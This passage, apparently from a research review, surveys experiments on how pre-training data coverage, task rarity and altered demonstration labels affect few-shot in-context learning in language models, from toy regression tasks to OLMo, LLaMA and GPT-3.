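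Individual characters were rare, but in 90% of the training sequences the model could find the answer by matching images and copying a label. That was probably the best-practised skill in the data. The experiment shows that a well-practised skill carries over to rare items, but it doesn't test what happens when the skill itself is rare.

### Competition between memory and the prompt

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, offer a theory of why rare classes have this effect. Their model makes two predictions for each question and combines them:

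f = α × g + (1 − α) × h

Here g is the prediction from memory, which ignores the examples, and h is the prediction from the labels in the prompt. The weight α (unrelated to the Zipf exponent) can vary by input, and training pushes it towards whichever prediction has the lower error.

The error of g depends on coverage. If a class of input has appeared N times in training and there are C possible labels, the avoidable part of the error shrinks roughly as

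(C − 1)/2 × ln(N)/N

With ten labels, this is about 1.0 after ten appearances, 0.2 after a hundred and 0.03 after a thousand. The error of h depends on how many of the examples in the prompt are irrelevant, not on N. The model should therefore rely on the prompt for rare classes and on memory for common ones, and it should switch from the prompt to memory for a class as training data accumulate.

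Researchers trained small transformers on five common classes, which made up 90% of the data, and five rare ones. They swapped the labels at test time, so a model would answer wrongly if it relied on memory and correctly if it used the single example in the prompt. In-context learning appeared and later faded as the training set grew, and it faded sooner for the common classes. With 95 rare classes instead of five, in-context learning was harder to establish but lasted longer. It did not fade when the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising unreliable.

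The same group also fine-tuned a real language model, Gemini Nano 1 (1.8 billion parameters), on eight questions about where people live, so that it learned, for example, that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then told both the original and the fine-tuned model in a prompt that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an imaginary city, and asked where she lives. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one.

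Extra coverage here made the model follow its prompt less, the opposite of what the coverage hypothesis would suggest. But these tests deliberately used prompts that conflicted with what the model had memorised. When a user's examples agree with what the model has memorised, the user loses nothing if the model ignores them. The theory does support the earlier point that examples add little on very common tasks.

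### Training on one part of the task space

The new tasks in the regression experiments came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Their tasks are also linear rules with ten weights, but each task's weight vector w is a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. The model trains only on tasks from a cap around one pole, and φ is the angle from the pole to the edge of the cap. The test tasks can come from anywhere on the sphere, including next to the opposite pole. Each prompt contains 50 examples.

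When φ was less than about 120°, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. With noisy answers, the change came at about 135°. Neither the number of layers nor the number of weights made a difference. A similar change occurred in a classification task and when the rules were small neural networks.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, rather than two thirds, because most of the surface is near the equator. The models that worked everywhere had therefore trained on nearly the whole space. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, a 120° cap contains 75% of the surface. More strikingly, models trained on a 45° cap, which is less than 1% of the surface in ten dimensions, already did somewhat better near the opposite pole than the ideal Bayesian predictor, which is limited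 to the nearest task inside the cap.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying both the size of the cap and the number of tasks (from 4 to 2,048). Models trained on too few tasks did poorly on new tasks even inside their own cap. Models trained on many tasks from a small cap could handle new tasks there but not elsewhere. A model needed both many tasks and a wide cap to succeed across the sphere. The number of tasks therefore doesn't fully measure their variety, which also depends on how much the tasks differ.

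### A new kind of rule

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained a GPT-2 model on one family of rules (linear rules, quadratic rules or small neural networks) and tested it on all three. Its error was close to zero on the family it was trained on. On another family, it did about as well as fitting a rule from its training family to the examples. For instance, a model trained on linear rules fits a linear rule to quadratic data. Because the inputs are symmetric around zero, x² has no linear relation to x, so even the best linear fit is useless.

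More varied training did not help models learn new kinds of rules. Wang and colleagues raised the number of linear training tasks from 1,000 to 1,000,000, far beyond the threshold in the earlier regression study, and the models still failed on quadratic rules and neural networks. A model trained on all three families did only about as well on a fourth as the best single-family model. In another experiment, training with more labels helped models use labels they had never seen, but only if the underlying rule was still linear.

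They also tested Llama-3-8B, a pre-trained language model. Each word had one of ten labels, set by a random linear rule applied to 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent the word inside the model. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples. The model did far better when the prompt repeated the same ten word-label pairs, so that it only had to look up the answer. A GPT-2 trained on a smaller version of the task learned it well, so transformers can learn this kind of task. But ordinary text contains nothing like a rule based on the numbers that represent words inside a model. The Llama result is therefore evidence that few-shot examples can fail on a kind of task that is practically absent from pre-training, but it provides little information about tasks that are merely uncommon.

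The two groups disagree partly about what counts as a new task. Wang and colleagues say their work refutes the claim of Raventós and colleagues, whose test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. But Wang and colleagues accept that models can learn new instances of a familiar family. Their results and those of Goddard and colleagues can both be right, because Goddard and colleagues changed the weights in the rule and kept its form, while Wang and colleagues changed the form.

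The two papers conflict over whether a model gives probability only to tasks within its pre-training distribution, as Wang and colleagues suggest. If that were strictly true, a model trained on a 45° cap could not beat the best predictor confined to the cap. The sphere evidence counts against this strict version, but both papers fit a looser one in which the model is confined to a family of rules.

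Even when trained on a single family of tasks, transformers can still fail on new tasks from that family. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed on linear rules at right angles to all their training rules, probably because their training never required some combinations of the inputs. Even a narrow cap, by contrast, contains rules that use all ten inputs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless linear problems and found that it became unreliable when the distribution of the answers changed, which would not have been a problem for a standard numerical method. These networks seem to learn more than a list of tasks, but not a fully general method of regression.

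### Coverage of the neighbours

In these experiments, models could learn a task from examples without having trained on it if they had trained on many varied tasks of the same family. They failed when the training tasks were few or the family was missing. Low coverage of the tested task is therefore not enough to explain a failure, and the number and variety of related tasks in the training data would be a better predictor. A programming language with few users may have many related tasks in the training data if its rules resemble those of common languages.

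We cannot use toy models to determine how close a neighbouring task has to be in language. In regression, the distance between two tasks is the distance between their lists of weights, but web text has no list of tasks or measure of their similarity. The thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found can't be applied to language either, because they differed by a factor of about eight between two small models trained on the same problem.

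Text may also require more variety than these experiments suggest. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on random processes in which each value depends on earlier ones. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on typical tasks when the dependence on the distant past was strong, but made hardly any difference when it was weak. Text is closer to the strong case, because a word can depend on something said many pages earlier.

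The regression studies also differ from language-model pre-training in that every training sequence is already a few-shot prompt, so the network is trained to learn from examples at every step. Web pages seldom have that form. The regression prompts also contain no instructions, and without examples ridge regression predicts zero for every task. The few-shot gain in such a model is therefore its whole ability. A language model can often do part of a task from the instruction alone, so its few-shot gain is only what the examples add, which none of the regression experiments measures.

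## Counting and adding tasks in real pre-training corpora

Researchers can study how well a real pre-training corpus covers a task by counting what it already contains, or by changing the corpus and training again. Researchers who counted found large differences in accuracy between common and rare items. Changing the corpus has given less consistent results, and in one case adding relevant text made demonstrations hurt performance.

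### Common and rare numbers in the Pile

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They then tested three open models trained on it, the largest of which, GPT-J-6B, has six billion parameters. For multiplication, they asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", ranked the first numbers by frequency and calculated a performance gap:

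gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

They did the same for addition and for seven conversions between units of time, such as decades to years. In two more tasks, they replaced "times" or "plus" with the symbol #, so the model had to infer the operation from the demonstrations.

With two demonstrations, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, and the gap was 77.6 points. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between the neighbouring numbers 23 and 24. The gap reached 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues ranked questions by how often the first number and the answer occur close together, as expected if the model had partly memorised its products.

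| Demonstrations | Multiplication: accuracy (%) | Gap | Multiplication with #: accuracy (%) | Gap | Decades to years: accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | – | – | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 5.7 | 20.9 | 96.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 9.4 | 31.3 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

This is good evidence for the accuracy claim. It also seems to support the gain claim, because the growth of the gap equals the difference in few-shot gain:

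G(common) − G(rare) = gap with k demonstrations − gap with none

For multiplication with two demonstrations, that is 77.6 − 18.0, or 59.6 points. But the zero-shot scores are too close to zero for this to mean much. On addition, GPT-J went from 1.6% with no demonstrations to 88.2% with two. Two solved sums can't have taught it to add, so the question alone presumably hadn't made the task clear. If the same thing happened with multiplication, the zero-shot test hid most of the difference between common and rare numbers, and the "gain" is little more than few-shot accuracy.

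Comparing two demonstrations with sixteen avoids much of this problem, and the results vary by task. In ordinary multiplication, the gap between common and rare numbers barely changed. With the # symbol, it almost tripled, so the extra demonstrations helped mainly on common numbers. In converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap closed completely.

The rarity in this study is also mild, since even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile and multiplication is a common task. Common numbers are often round, too, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may not have removed every confounder.

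*Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared two pre-training corpora, the Pile and C4, with a large set of benchmarks. Similarity between the training text and the test questions correlated with performance on multilingual datasets but not on the other benchmarks. The similarity measures also did not correlate with one another, so a finding about "coverage" may depend on the measure used.

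### When related text makes examples harmful

A more direct approach is to train the same model on different corpora. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this with HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*. They divided its corpus by source (blogs, news, community sites, comments, a question-and-answer site, an encyclopedia and a set of public datasets) and trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on single sources and on mixtures.

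One of their tests was to sort news headlines into seven topics, with either no demonstrations or 70. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Always choosing the most common topic scores 8.26.

| Training text | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 42.79 | 59.57 | +16.78 |
| Blogs | 49.34 | 60.68 | +11.34 |
| News | 48.03 | 14.36 | −33.67 |
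| Question-and-answer site and encyclopedia | 37.71 | 42.84 | +5.13 |
| The same two sources and news | 51.89 | 27.54 | −24.35 |

The news model was among the best at this task without demonstrations but among the worst with them. Adding news to a pre-training corpus of question-and-answer and encyclopedia text raised the zero-shot score by 14 points and lowered the few-shot score by 15. In this case, more coverage of the subject coincided with a much lower few-shot gain.

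Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the low few-shot scores, because the models differed much less after Shin and colleagues fine-tuned them, or trained them further on the task itself. The news model may instead have scored low because its training data contained few long lists of short, labelled items, although Shin and colleagues did not test this.

News articles cover the subject of the headlines, but they may not include examples of sorting headlines. The question-and-answer site is a better test of task coverage for translation, because about 2.5% of its questions are from Koreans asking about English, often with sentence pairs. Of the seven models trained on a single source, only the one trained on this site translated from Korean to English better with four demonstrations than with none. Its BLEU score rose from 4.64 to 6.81. This fits the coverage hypothesis, but when the training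 text also included the encyclopedia, demonstrations lowered the score from 11.51 to 8.99.

The variety of the training data seems to have mattered more than its volume. With demonstrations, a model trained on a random sample of 6 billion tokens from the whole corpus scored 30.24 on the headlines, while a model trained on 150 billion tokens of community sites and news scored 8.19. The regression experiments with many and few training tasks had suggested the same.

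### Passages that teach models to use examples

Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, looked for individual passages that improve in-context learning. They searched 2.5 million passages, about 3% of the pre-training data for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. For each passage they calculated the gradient, the direction training on it would move the model's weights. They then briefly trained the model again on the passages, fewer than 2,000 in all, whose gradients were most similar to those of few-shot prompts for a given task.

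The largest improvement was in detecting spam text messages. With four demonstrations per class, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.7%, compared with 46.6% after training on the same amount of randomly chosen text. Zero-shot accuracy stayed at about 44%, so the model improved almost only when given demonstrations. The method worked on four of the six tasks, and passages chosen for one task often helped with others.

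The useful passages were no closer in domain to the tasks than random passages were, but they contained more rare words and word fragments. Chan, Santoro and colleagues similarly found that rare classes encourage in-context learning. The earlier text in the useful passages also helped less than usual in predicting the next word. Han and colleagues suggest that such passages force a model to identify which parts of a long context matter. That part of their analysis is correlational, since they did not train on passages selected for rare words alone.

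Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, proposed parallel structures as a more specific source of in-context learning. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases that follow similar templates in the same stretch of text. In a medical report, for example, "mortality rates again in 2015" may come shortly before "infant mortality in 2013". Ordinary text contains few worked examples but many such pairs, and each pair resembles two demonstrations of a small task.

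To find them, Chen and colleagues gave a small model one training step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it became better at predicting the last token of the later one:

strength = log p(last token, after the step) − log p(last token, before the step)

They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. They tested the models on nine tasks, including changing verb tenses and copying a sequence, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in each prompt.

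| What the experimenters damaged | Average relative fall in in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text but are not in parallel structures | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures, except repeated phrases | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

Accuracy here means accuracy above random guessing. Fine-tuning the damaged models on 128 examples gave about the same results whether they had lost parallel structures or random tokens. So the models could still learn the tasks through training but had become worse at learning them from a prompt.

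The 51% is limited as evidence for two reasons. The random tokens removed parallel structures, but they also taught the models that a pattern in the text is likely to break, which is a harsher treatment than never seeing the pattern. The effect was also proportionally weaker in larger models. In-context accuracy fell from 17.3 to 5.1 points above chance in the smallest model, and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest.

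Han's and Chen's results suggest that models learn to use demonstrations from text that may be unrelated to the task. A shortage of such text could explain why a model is bad at few-shot prompting in general. It is a poor explanation for why a model uses demonstrations well on common tasks but badly on rare ones, unless the rare tasks need a kind of pattern that seldom appeared in pre-training.

### Adding an invented task to OLMo

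Inserting an invented task into a corpus can separate the task's rarity from its other properties, which counting existing tasks can't do. Huang and colleagues added two invented tasks to OLMo's training text, both using 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the sequence "address analyze pony" meant that "address" had a lower value than "analyze", with "pony" standing for "true". In the addition task, the third token's value was the sum of the first two tokens' values, wrapping round to 0 after 99. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 possible instances for testing, so a model had to learn the hidden order or the addition rule and not just memorise sequences.

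The tasks appeared at frequencies from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ instances per token of training text. Huang and colleagues chose this range to match tasks that occur naturally in the corpus, such as completing a sum of two numbers below 100. For the comparison task, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ is one instance in each batch of about 4 million tokens. Over the full run of 50,000 batches, each training instance would appear about ten times.

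They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. With ten to a hundred comparison instances per batch, models that were equally good at predicting ordinary text were also about equally good at comparison, regardless of size. With one instance per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, each at a different level of error, while the larger ones continued to learn. Addition was harder. Only the larger models learned to apply the rule to unseen pairs, and only when addition was relatively frequent in the training data.

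Larger models still reached a lower error on the comparison task with one instance per batch and an equal computing budget, so the extra computation they use does not fully explain their advantage.

### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that must solve several regression tasks but has room for only N features, meaning N properties of the input that it can keep track of. The value of a feature is

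u = π × λ

where π is the frequency of the task and λ is how much the feature reduces the error on that task. They prove that the best network of a given size keeps the N features with the highest u.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has features with λ equal to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has a single feature with λ equal to 1. Weighted by these shares, the common task's features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task, although it could easily learn the rare task if trained on it alone. A network with room for five also learns the rare task. More training doesn't help the smaller network. In the experiments, tasks that had not fitted after 100,000 steps still had not after a million.

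The training process adds a second difficulty, which is forgetting. Each rare example moves the weights slightly towards the rare task, and the common examples that follow move them back. In a version with one neuron and two tasks, the trace of a rare example shrinks after G common examples by a factor of about

e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of a training step. With η at 0.01, about 14% of the trace remains after 100 common examples and almost nothing after 1,000. A larger network can learn its common tasks so well that they hardly change the weights any more, and the traces of rare examples then last long enough to build up.

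OLMo behaved similarly. When Huang and colleagues inserted the comparison task in bursts, with N instances every N batches, longer gaps led to higher error even though the total number of instances was the same. Ordinary text also disturbed the neurons the task relied on in the 20-million-parameter model, but had almost no effect on them in the billion-parameter model. A count over the whole corpus would not reflect the spacing of the instances or the size of the model.

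These experiments bear on how ε, the error that more demonstrations may not remove, depends on coverage, which the Bayesian theory leaves open. In OLMo, the error on a rare task stayed high in small models and fell in larger ones. If the same holds for natural tasks, demonstrations may fail on a rare task because the model never learned the rule properly. Testing this in OLMo would require changing the data further, because each invented instance appeared alone at the start of a training text and the models never saw several in a row.

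How much a few instances help also depends on the rest of the training. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), models trained without arithmetic problems involving zero struggled to solve them. Adding a small number of these problems to the training data raised accuracy quickly, and a model that had first trained on language needed fewer of them than one that had not.

### Counting countries during training

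A model can also appear to have learned a task when its answers only track frequency in the training data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they counted how often each name had appeared in training so far. They then used a regression to test whether the names' frequency, their order in the question or the true values best predicted the model's answers.

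Models with 163 million parameters first chose whichever country they had seen more often, which is a fair guess because larger countries tend to get more mentions. Next they favoured a position, such as the first country named. Whether they learned to compare the true values depended on how many worked comparisons the experimenters had added to 1.1 billion tokens of text. With none or 0.01%, the models never stopped choosing by position. With 0.1%, they began to use the true values after about 2,500 steps, and with 1%, they did so within the first 1,000.

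As a percentage of the data, this threshold is far higher than the frequencies in the OLMo experiment, but the absolute numbers are similar. At about 20 tokens per sentence, 0.1% of the data is about 55,000 comparisons, each seen twice. In OLMo, one invented instance per batch adds up to about 50,000. Studies that report coverage only as a percentage can therefore be hard to compare.

Making all countries about equally common in the training data reduced the models' early reliance on frequency and helped them learn the real comparison sooner. However, balancing the countries meant selecting different documents, which may also have changed the subject matter.

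Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo-2 models trained on natural text. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion model began to use the true areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. In 15 of 18 versions of the comparison task, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion model's earliest answers. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller value, where choosing the more familiar name is usually wrong.

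This offers another possible explanation for correlations between frequency and accuracy. A model may do better on common items because it knows more about them, or because familiar answers happen to be right more often. The second explanation applies less easily to multiplication, where the model must produce a number instead of choosing between two names. Chan and colleagues studied which answers the models gave, not how much demonstrations improved them.

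### Translation pairs as a test of few-shot gain

Apart from the HyperCLOVA study, translation experiments come closest to varying coverage and measuring few-shot gain. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined PaLM, a Google model whose training text contained some translations by accident. The researchers trained small versions with and without the passages containing translation pairs, which were only 0.5% of the data, and tested them with no demonstrations and with five. Removing the pairs had a large effect on the 1-billion-parameter model's five-shot scores for well-resourced languages. The effect was smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the importance of a given amount of coverage again depended on model size.

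*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports on the opposite change, adding translated sentence pairs to the training data. When the pairs came at the beginning of training, the model's translation improved, but it needed few-shot examples to perform well, as the activation account predicts. The ability disappeared completely once the pairs ran out and training continued on other text, even though a count of the full corpus would still have included every pair.

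## Experiments that alter the examples

The translation studies show that demonstrations can bring out what a model learned in pre-training, but not whether they also teach it anything. Altering the demonstrations tests this more directly. Wrong labels should mislead the model if it learns the task from the demonstrations, but do little harm if the demonstrations only activate a task it already knows. Experiments have found both effects, and the labels matter more in larger models.

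### What each alteration tests

Suppose a prompt contains short film reviews, each with a label, and ends with a new, clearly favourable review. The table shows how a model would answer if it relied only on task recognition or only on task learning.

| Labels in the prompt | Example | Answer by task recognition | Answer by task learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "great film" = positive | positive | positive |
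| Random | a coin toss decides each label | positive | a guess |
| Flipped | "great film" = negative | positive | negative |
| Abstract | "great film" = 7, "dull film" = 3 | a guess | 7 |

A model can recognise the task despite random labels because the film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" in the prompt still indicate what the task is. With abstract labels, such as numbers, it has to learn from the pairs what each label means.

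Random labels should severely reduce accuracy when the model has no known task to recognise. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes such a case, in which a transformer trained on a synthetic task reached 78.3% accuracy with correct labels and 49.6%, or about chance, with shuffled ones.

### Random labels on familiar tasks

Min and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2022. They used six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters (GPT-3), on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They scored each model in two ways, by the probability of the label given the text and by the probability of the text given the label, and counted these as 12 models. Replacing the demonstrations' labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all 12. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification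 and 1.7 in multiple choice.

In some cases, prompts in which every label was wrong preserved most of the few-shot gain. GPT-J kept 97% of it on multiple-choice questions, although its classification scores fell by nearly 10 points. Other changes often lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the task's texts with sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores typically fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the real label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Demonstrations that did not pair texts with labels were about as useful as no demonstrations, or worse.

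Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned in pre-training to connect, for example, an enthusiastic review with the word "positive". They suggested that in-context learning may fail without such a link, but this is an extrapolation because they did not test tasks known to be scarce in pre-training. They call their datasets low-resource because each has fewer than 10,000 labelled training examples, but similar text may still be common in pre-training, since the web contains many product reviews and news stories.

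The result shows that few-shot examples can improve performance without teaching the model the task's rule. On these datasets, most of the gain came from seeing typical texts, the possible labels and the format. Some effects were much larger than the averages, however. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on one set of financial sentences.

### Larger models and longer prompts

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used random labels to measure task recognition and abstract labels to measure task learning. They tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families on 16 classification datasets. In the abstract condition, they removed all instructions and randomly reassigned the labels for each prompt, because even the label "0" was biased towards "negative".

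Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was already about 10 points above chance after eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels was usually lower than with random labels in small models, but it rose steeply in large models as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. These two patterns resemble the two modes in Lin and Lee's theory, in which retrieval dominates in short prompts and learning dominates in longer ones.

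With abstract labels, accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks such as natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment classification. Numbers and letters also worked better as labels than symbols such as "@", possibly because they are more common in pre-training text. The underlying tasks were still familiar, however. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn new names for the two categories, and Pan and colleagues accept that this might be an advanced form of task recognition.

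Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claim that random labels do little harm. They measured the probability that models gave to the correct label, which can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same. With LLaMA-2-70B and as many demonstrations as fitted in the prompt, random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct label by 0.51 on film reviews, equivalent to a fall in probability from 90% to 54%. A model choosing between two labels would still pick the correct one at 54%, so its accuracy would not change.

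The drop was 0.80 for news topics but 0.04 for one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. LLaMA-2-70B did worse with random labels on all nine datasets. Smaller models usually did too, on tasks they could do. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw smaller effects because they measured only accuracy, used no more than 16 demonstrations, tested only one model above 20 billion parameters and included tasks on which some models performed close to chance.

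Kossen and colleagues also tested a mapping that could not have been in the pre-training data. Two of them took their own private messages and asked models which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with size and with more examples. The models may well have learned authorship identification in general during pre-training, but they could learn these two writing styles only from the prompt. This result is good evidence against the strong form of the activation account.

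### When the examples contradict pre-training

Flipped labels make the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in pre-training. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, models learned to give the flipped answers more often than chance, but their confidence plateaued well below its level with normal labels. Extra instructions about the flip helped at first but made no difference later. Models learned abstract labels faster than flipped labels but more slowly than normal ones.

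Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context examples can't fully overcome preferences from pre-training. Their prompts were already as long as the models allowed, so they couldn't test whether more examples would. Still, the result suggests that demonstrations may fail on a rare task because the model does a more common task instead, as when GPT-4 gave ordinary sums after two examples of biased addition. High coverage of the common task would then be part of the explanation, along with low coverage of the rare one.

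The order of the demonstrations also mattered. When the labels switched halfway through a prompt, either from normal to flipped or the reverse, the model's predictions by the end leaned towards the later rule. The model had seen equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, so it gave more weight to those closest to the question. An ideal Bayesian learner with a fixed task would weight all the examples equally.

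These results all come from models released by 2023. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the flipped-label test on OLMo3 and Apertus, two newer model families whose developers publish their training data and intermediate versions. On a set of film reviews, the smaller models consistently gave the memorised answer, while the larger ones often followed the flipped labels, which agrees with the earlier evidence on model size.

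But the same model could switch between the two behaviours from one stage of pre-training to the next. In a related test, the demonstrations had the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the question was 68 − 60. A model that continued the sequence would output 4 instead of the correct answer, 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% on such questions after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

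Between the first two of those measurements, the model read less than 1% more text, so its total coverage of subtraction can hardly have changed. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. Whatever the cause, a few-shot failure in one version of a model is weak evidence about what its whole training corpus lacked.

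### New tasks from familiar parts

*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used altered demonstrations to compare three hypotheses. The first is that models only select a task seen in pre-training. The second is that pre-training gives them a general learning algorithm, which they apply to whatever is in the prompt. The third, the structured task hypothesis, is that models combine known tasks into new ones. Most of the experiments used LLaMA2-70B and three datasets, two of reviews and one of news topics.

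To test the first hypothesis, Li and colleagues replaced each label with an arbitrary token, so that "positive" might become "lamp". The resulting task is very unlikely to have appeared in the pre-training data. The model performed near chance with a few demonstrations, but its F1 score rose above 80% with more, and on two of the datasets the score matched the one obtained with normal labels. Simply selecting a task learned in pre-training can't account for this improvement.

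Li and colleagues then kept the labels and altered the texts instead, including template words such as "Review". The model now scored at or below chance however many demonstrations it saw. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored about 50% when trained on the same examples, compared with 41% for guessing, so the altered texts still contained some information that the language model failed to use. They take this as evidence against a general learning algorithm.

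They regard the two altered tasks as essentially the same, but the second requires the model to learn much more. With altered labels, the model has to learn only two to four new associations and can otherwise rely on its knowledge of English. With altered texts, it can't use that knowledge, and a few dozen reviews aren't enough to teach it the meanings of thousands of words. Even the logistic regression beat guessing by only nine points. The experiment is better evidence that few-shot learning depends on familiar inputs than that models have no learning algorithm at all.

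The evidence for the structured task hypothesis comes from splitting the altered-label task into ordinary classification and translating the normal label into the arbitrary one. Li and colleagues tested the translation step separately, using 500 random translations. A model's score on this step correlated with its score on the whole task, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.42. This fits the idea that the model combines the two steps, but the correlation may also arise because some tokens are harder to produce in either test.

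Familiar translations were also easier. The table gives F1 scores on DBPedia, a dataset with many more categories than the others, after 32 demonstrations.

| How the new label relates to the old one | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Synonym | 95.8 |
| Keyword from the same subject | 93.3 |
| Antonym | 84.5 |
| Random token | 59.8 |

In the random case, the prompt already contained the correct pair, so the model only had to look it up. A linear regression trained on the same pairs scored 99.9%. With only two labels, LLaMA2-70B scored above 90% on random translations, so the difficulty depended on how many unfamiliar pairs it had to handle at once.

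This makes the question for rare tasks how well the model has learned the task's parts, rather than how often the whole task appeared in pre-training. The earlier experiments with multi-step arithmetic also suggested this, but in those the experimenters supplied the steps. Here the model apparently inferred how to combine the parts from inputs and final answers alone, but the evidence for that is indirect and comes from a single family of models.

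### Separate components for recognition and learning

If task recognition and task learning are different abilities, they may depend on different parts of the network. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads behind each ability. Attention heads are the transformer components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The models studied included Llama 3, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, which are newer than those in most of the label studies.

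Each head adds a vector, a, to the model's internal state, and each word in the vocabulary has its own output vector, w. Let P be the projection onto the space spanned by the vectors of the label words. Yang and colleagues gave every head two scores:

recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average of a · (w_correct − w_wrong) / ‖Pa‖, taken over the wrong labels

A head with a high recognition score pushes the model towards the label words in general, while one with a high learning score pushes it towards the correct label and away from the others.

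Yang and colleagues then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were a permitted label fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the model still mostly chose a permitted label.

Altering the demonstrations gave matching results. Disabling the learning heads had little effect when the experimenters scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no meaningful link between text and label. When they instead replaced the label words with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", disabling the heads that recognised the original labels had little effect. Recognition heads were also largely the same across datasets, while learning heads varied.

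This is strong evidence for two separable processes, but the names "recognition" and "learning" are broader than what the scores measure. Recognition here means identifying which words are possible answers, not which task the prompt calls for. A "learning" head might use knowledge of sentiment from pre-training to choose between the labels. When Yang and colleagues added the output of the recognition heads to a zero-shot prompt, accuracy rose to about the few-shot level, so on these common tasks the demonstrations helped mostly by indicating what kind of answer to give.

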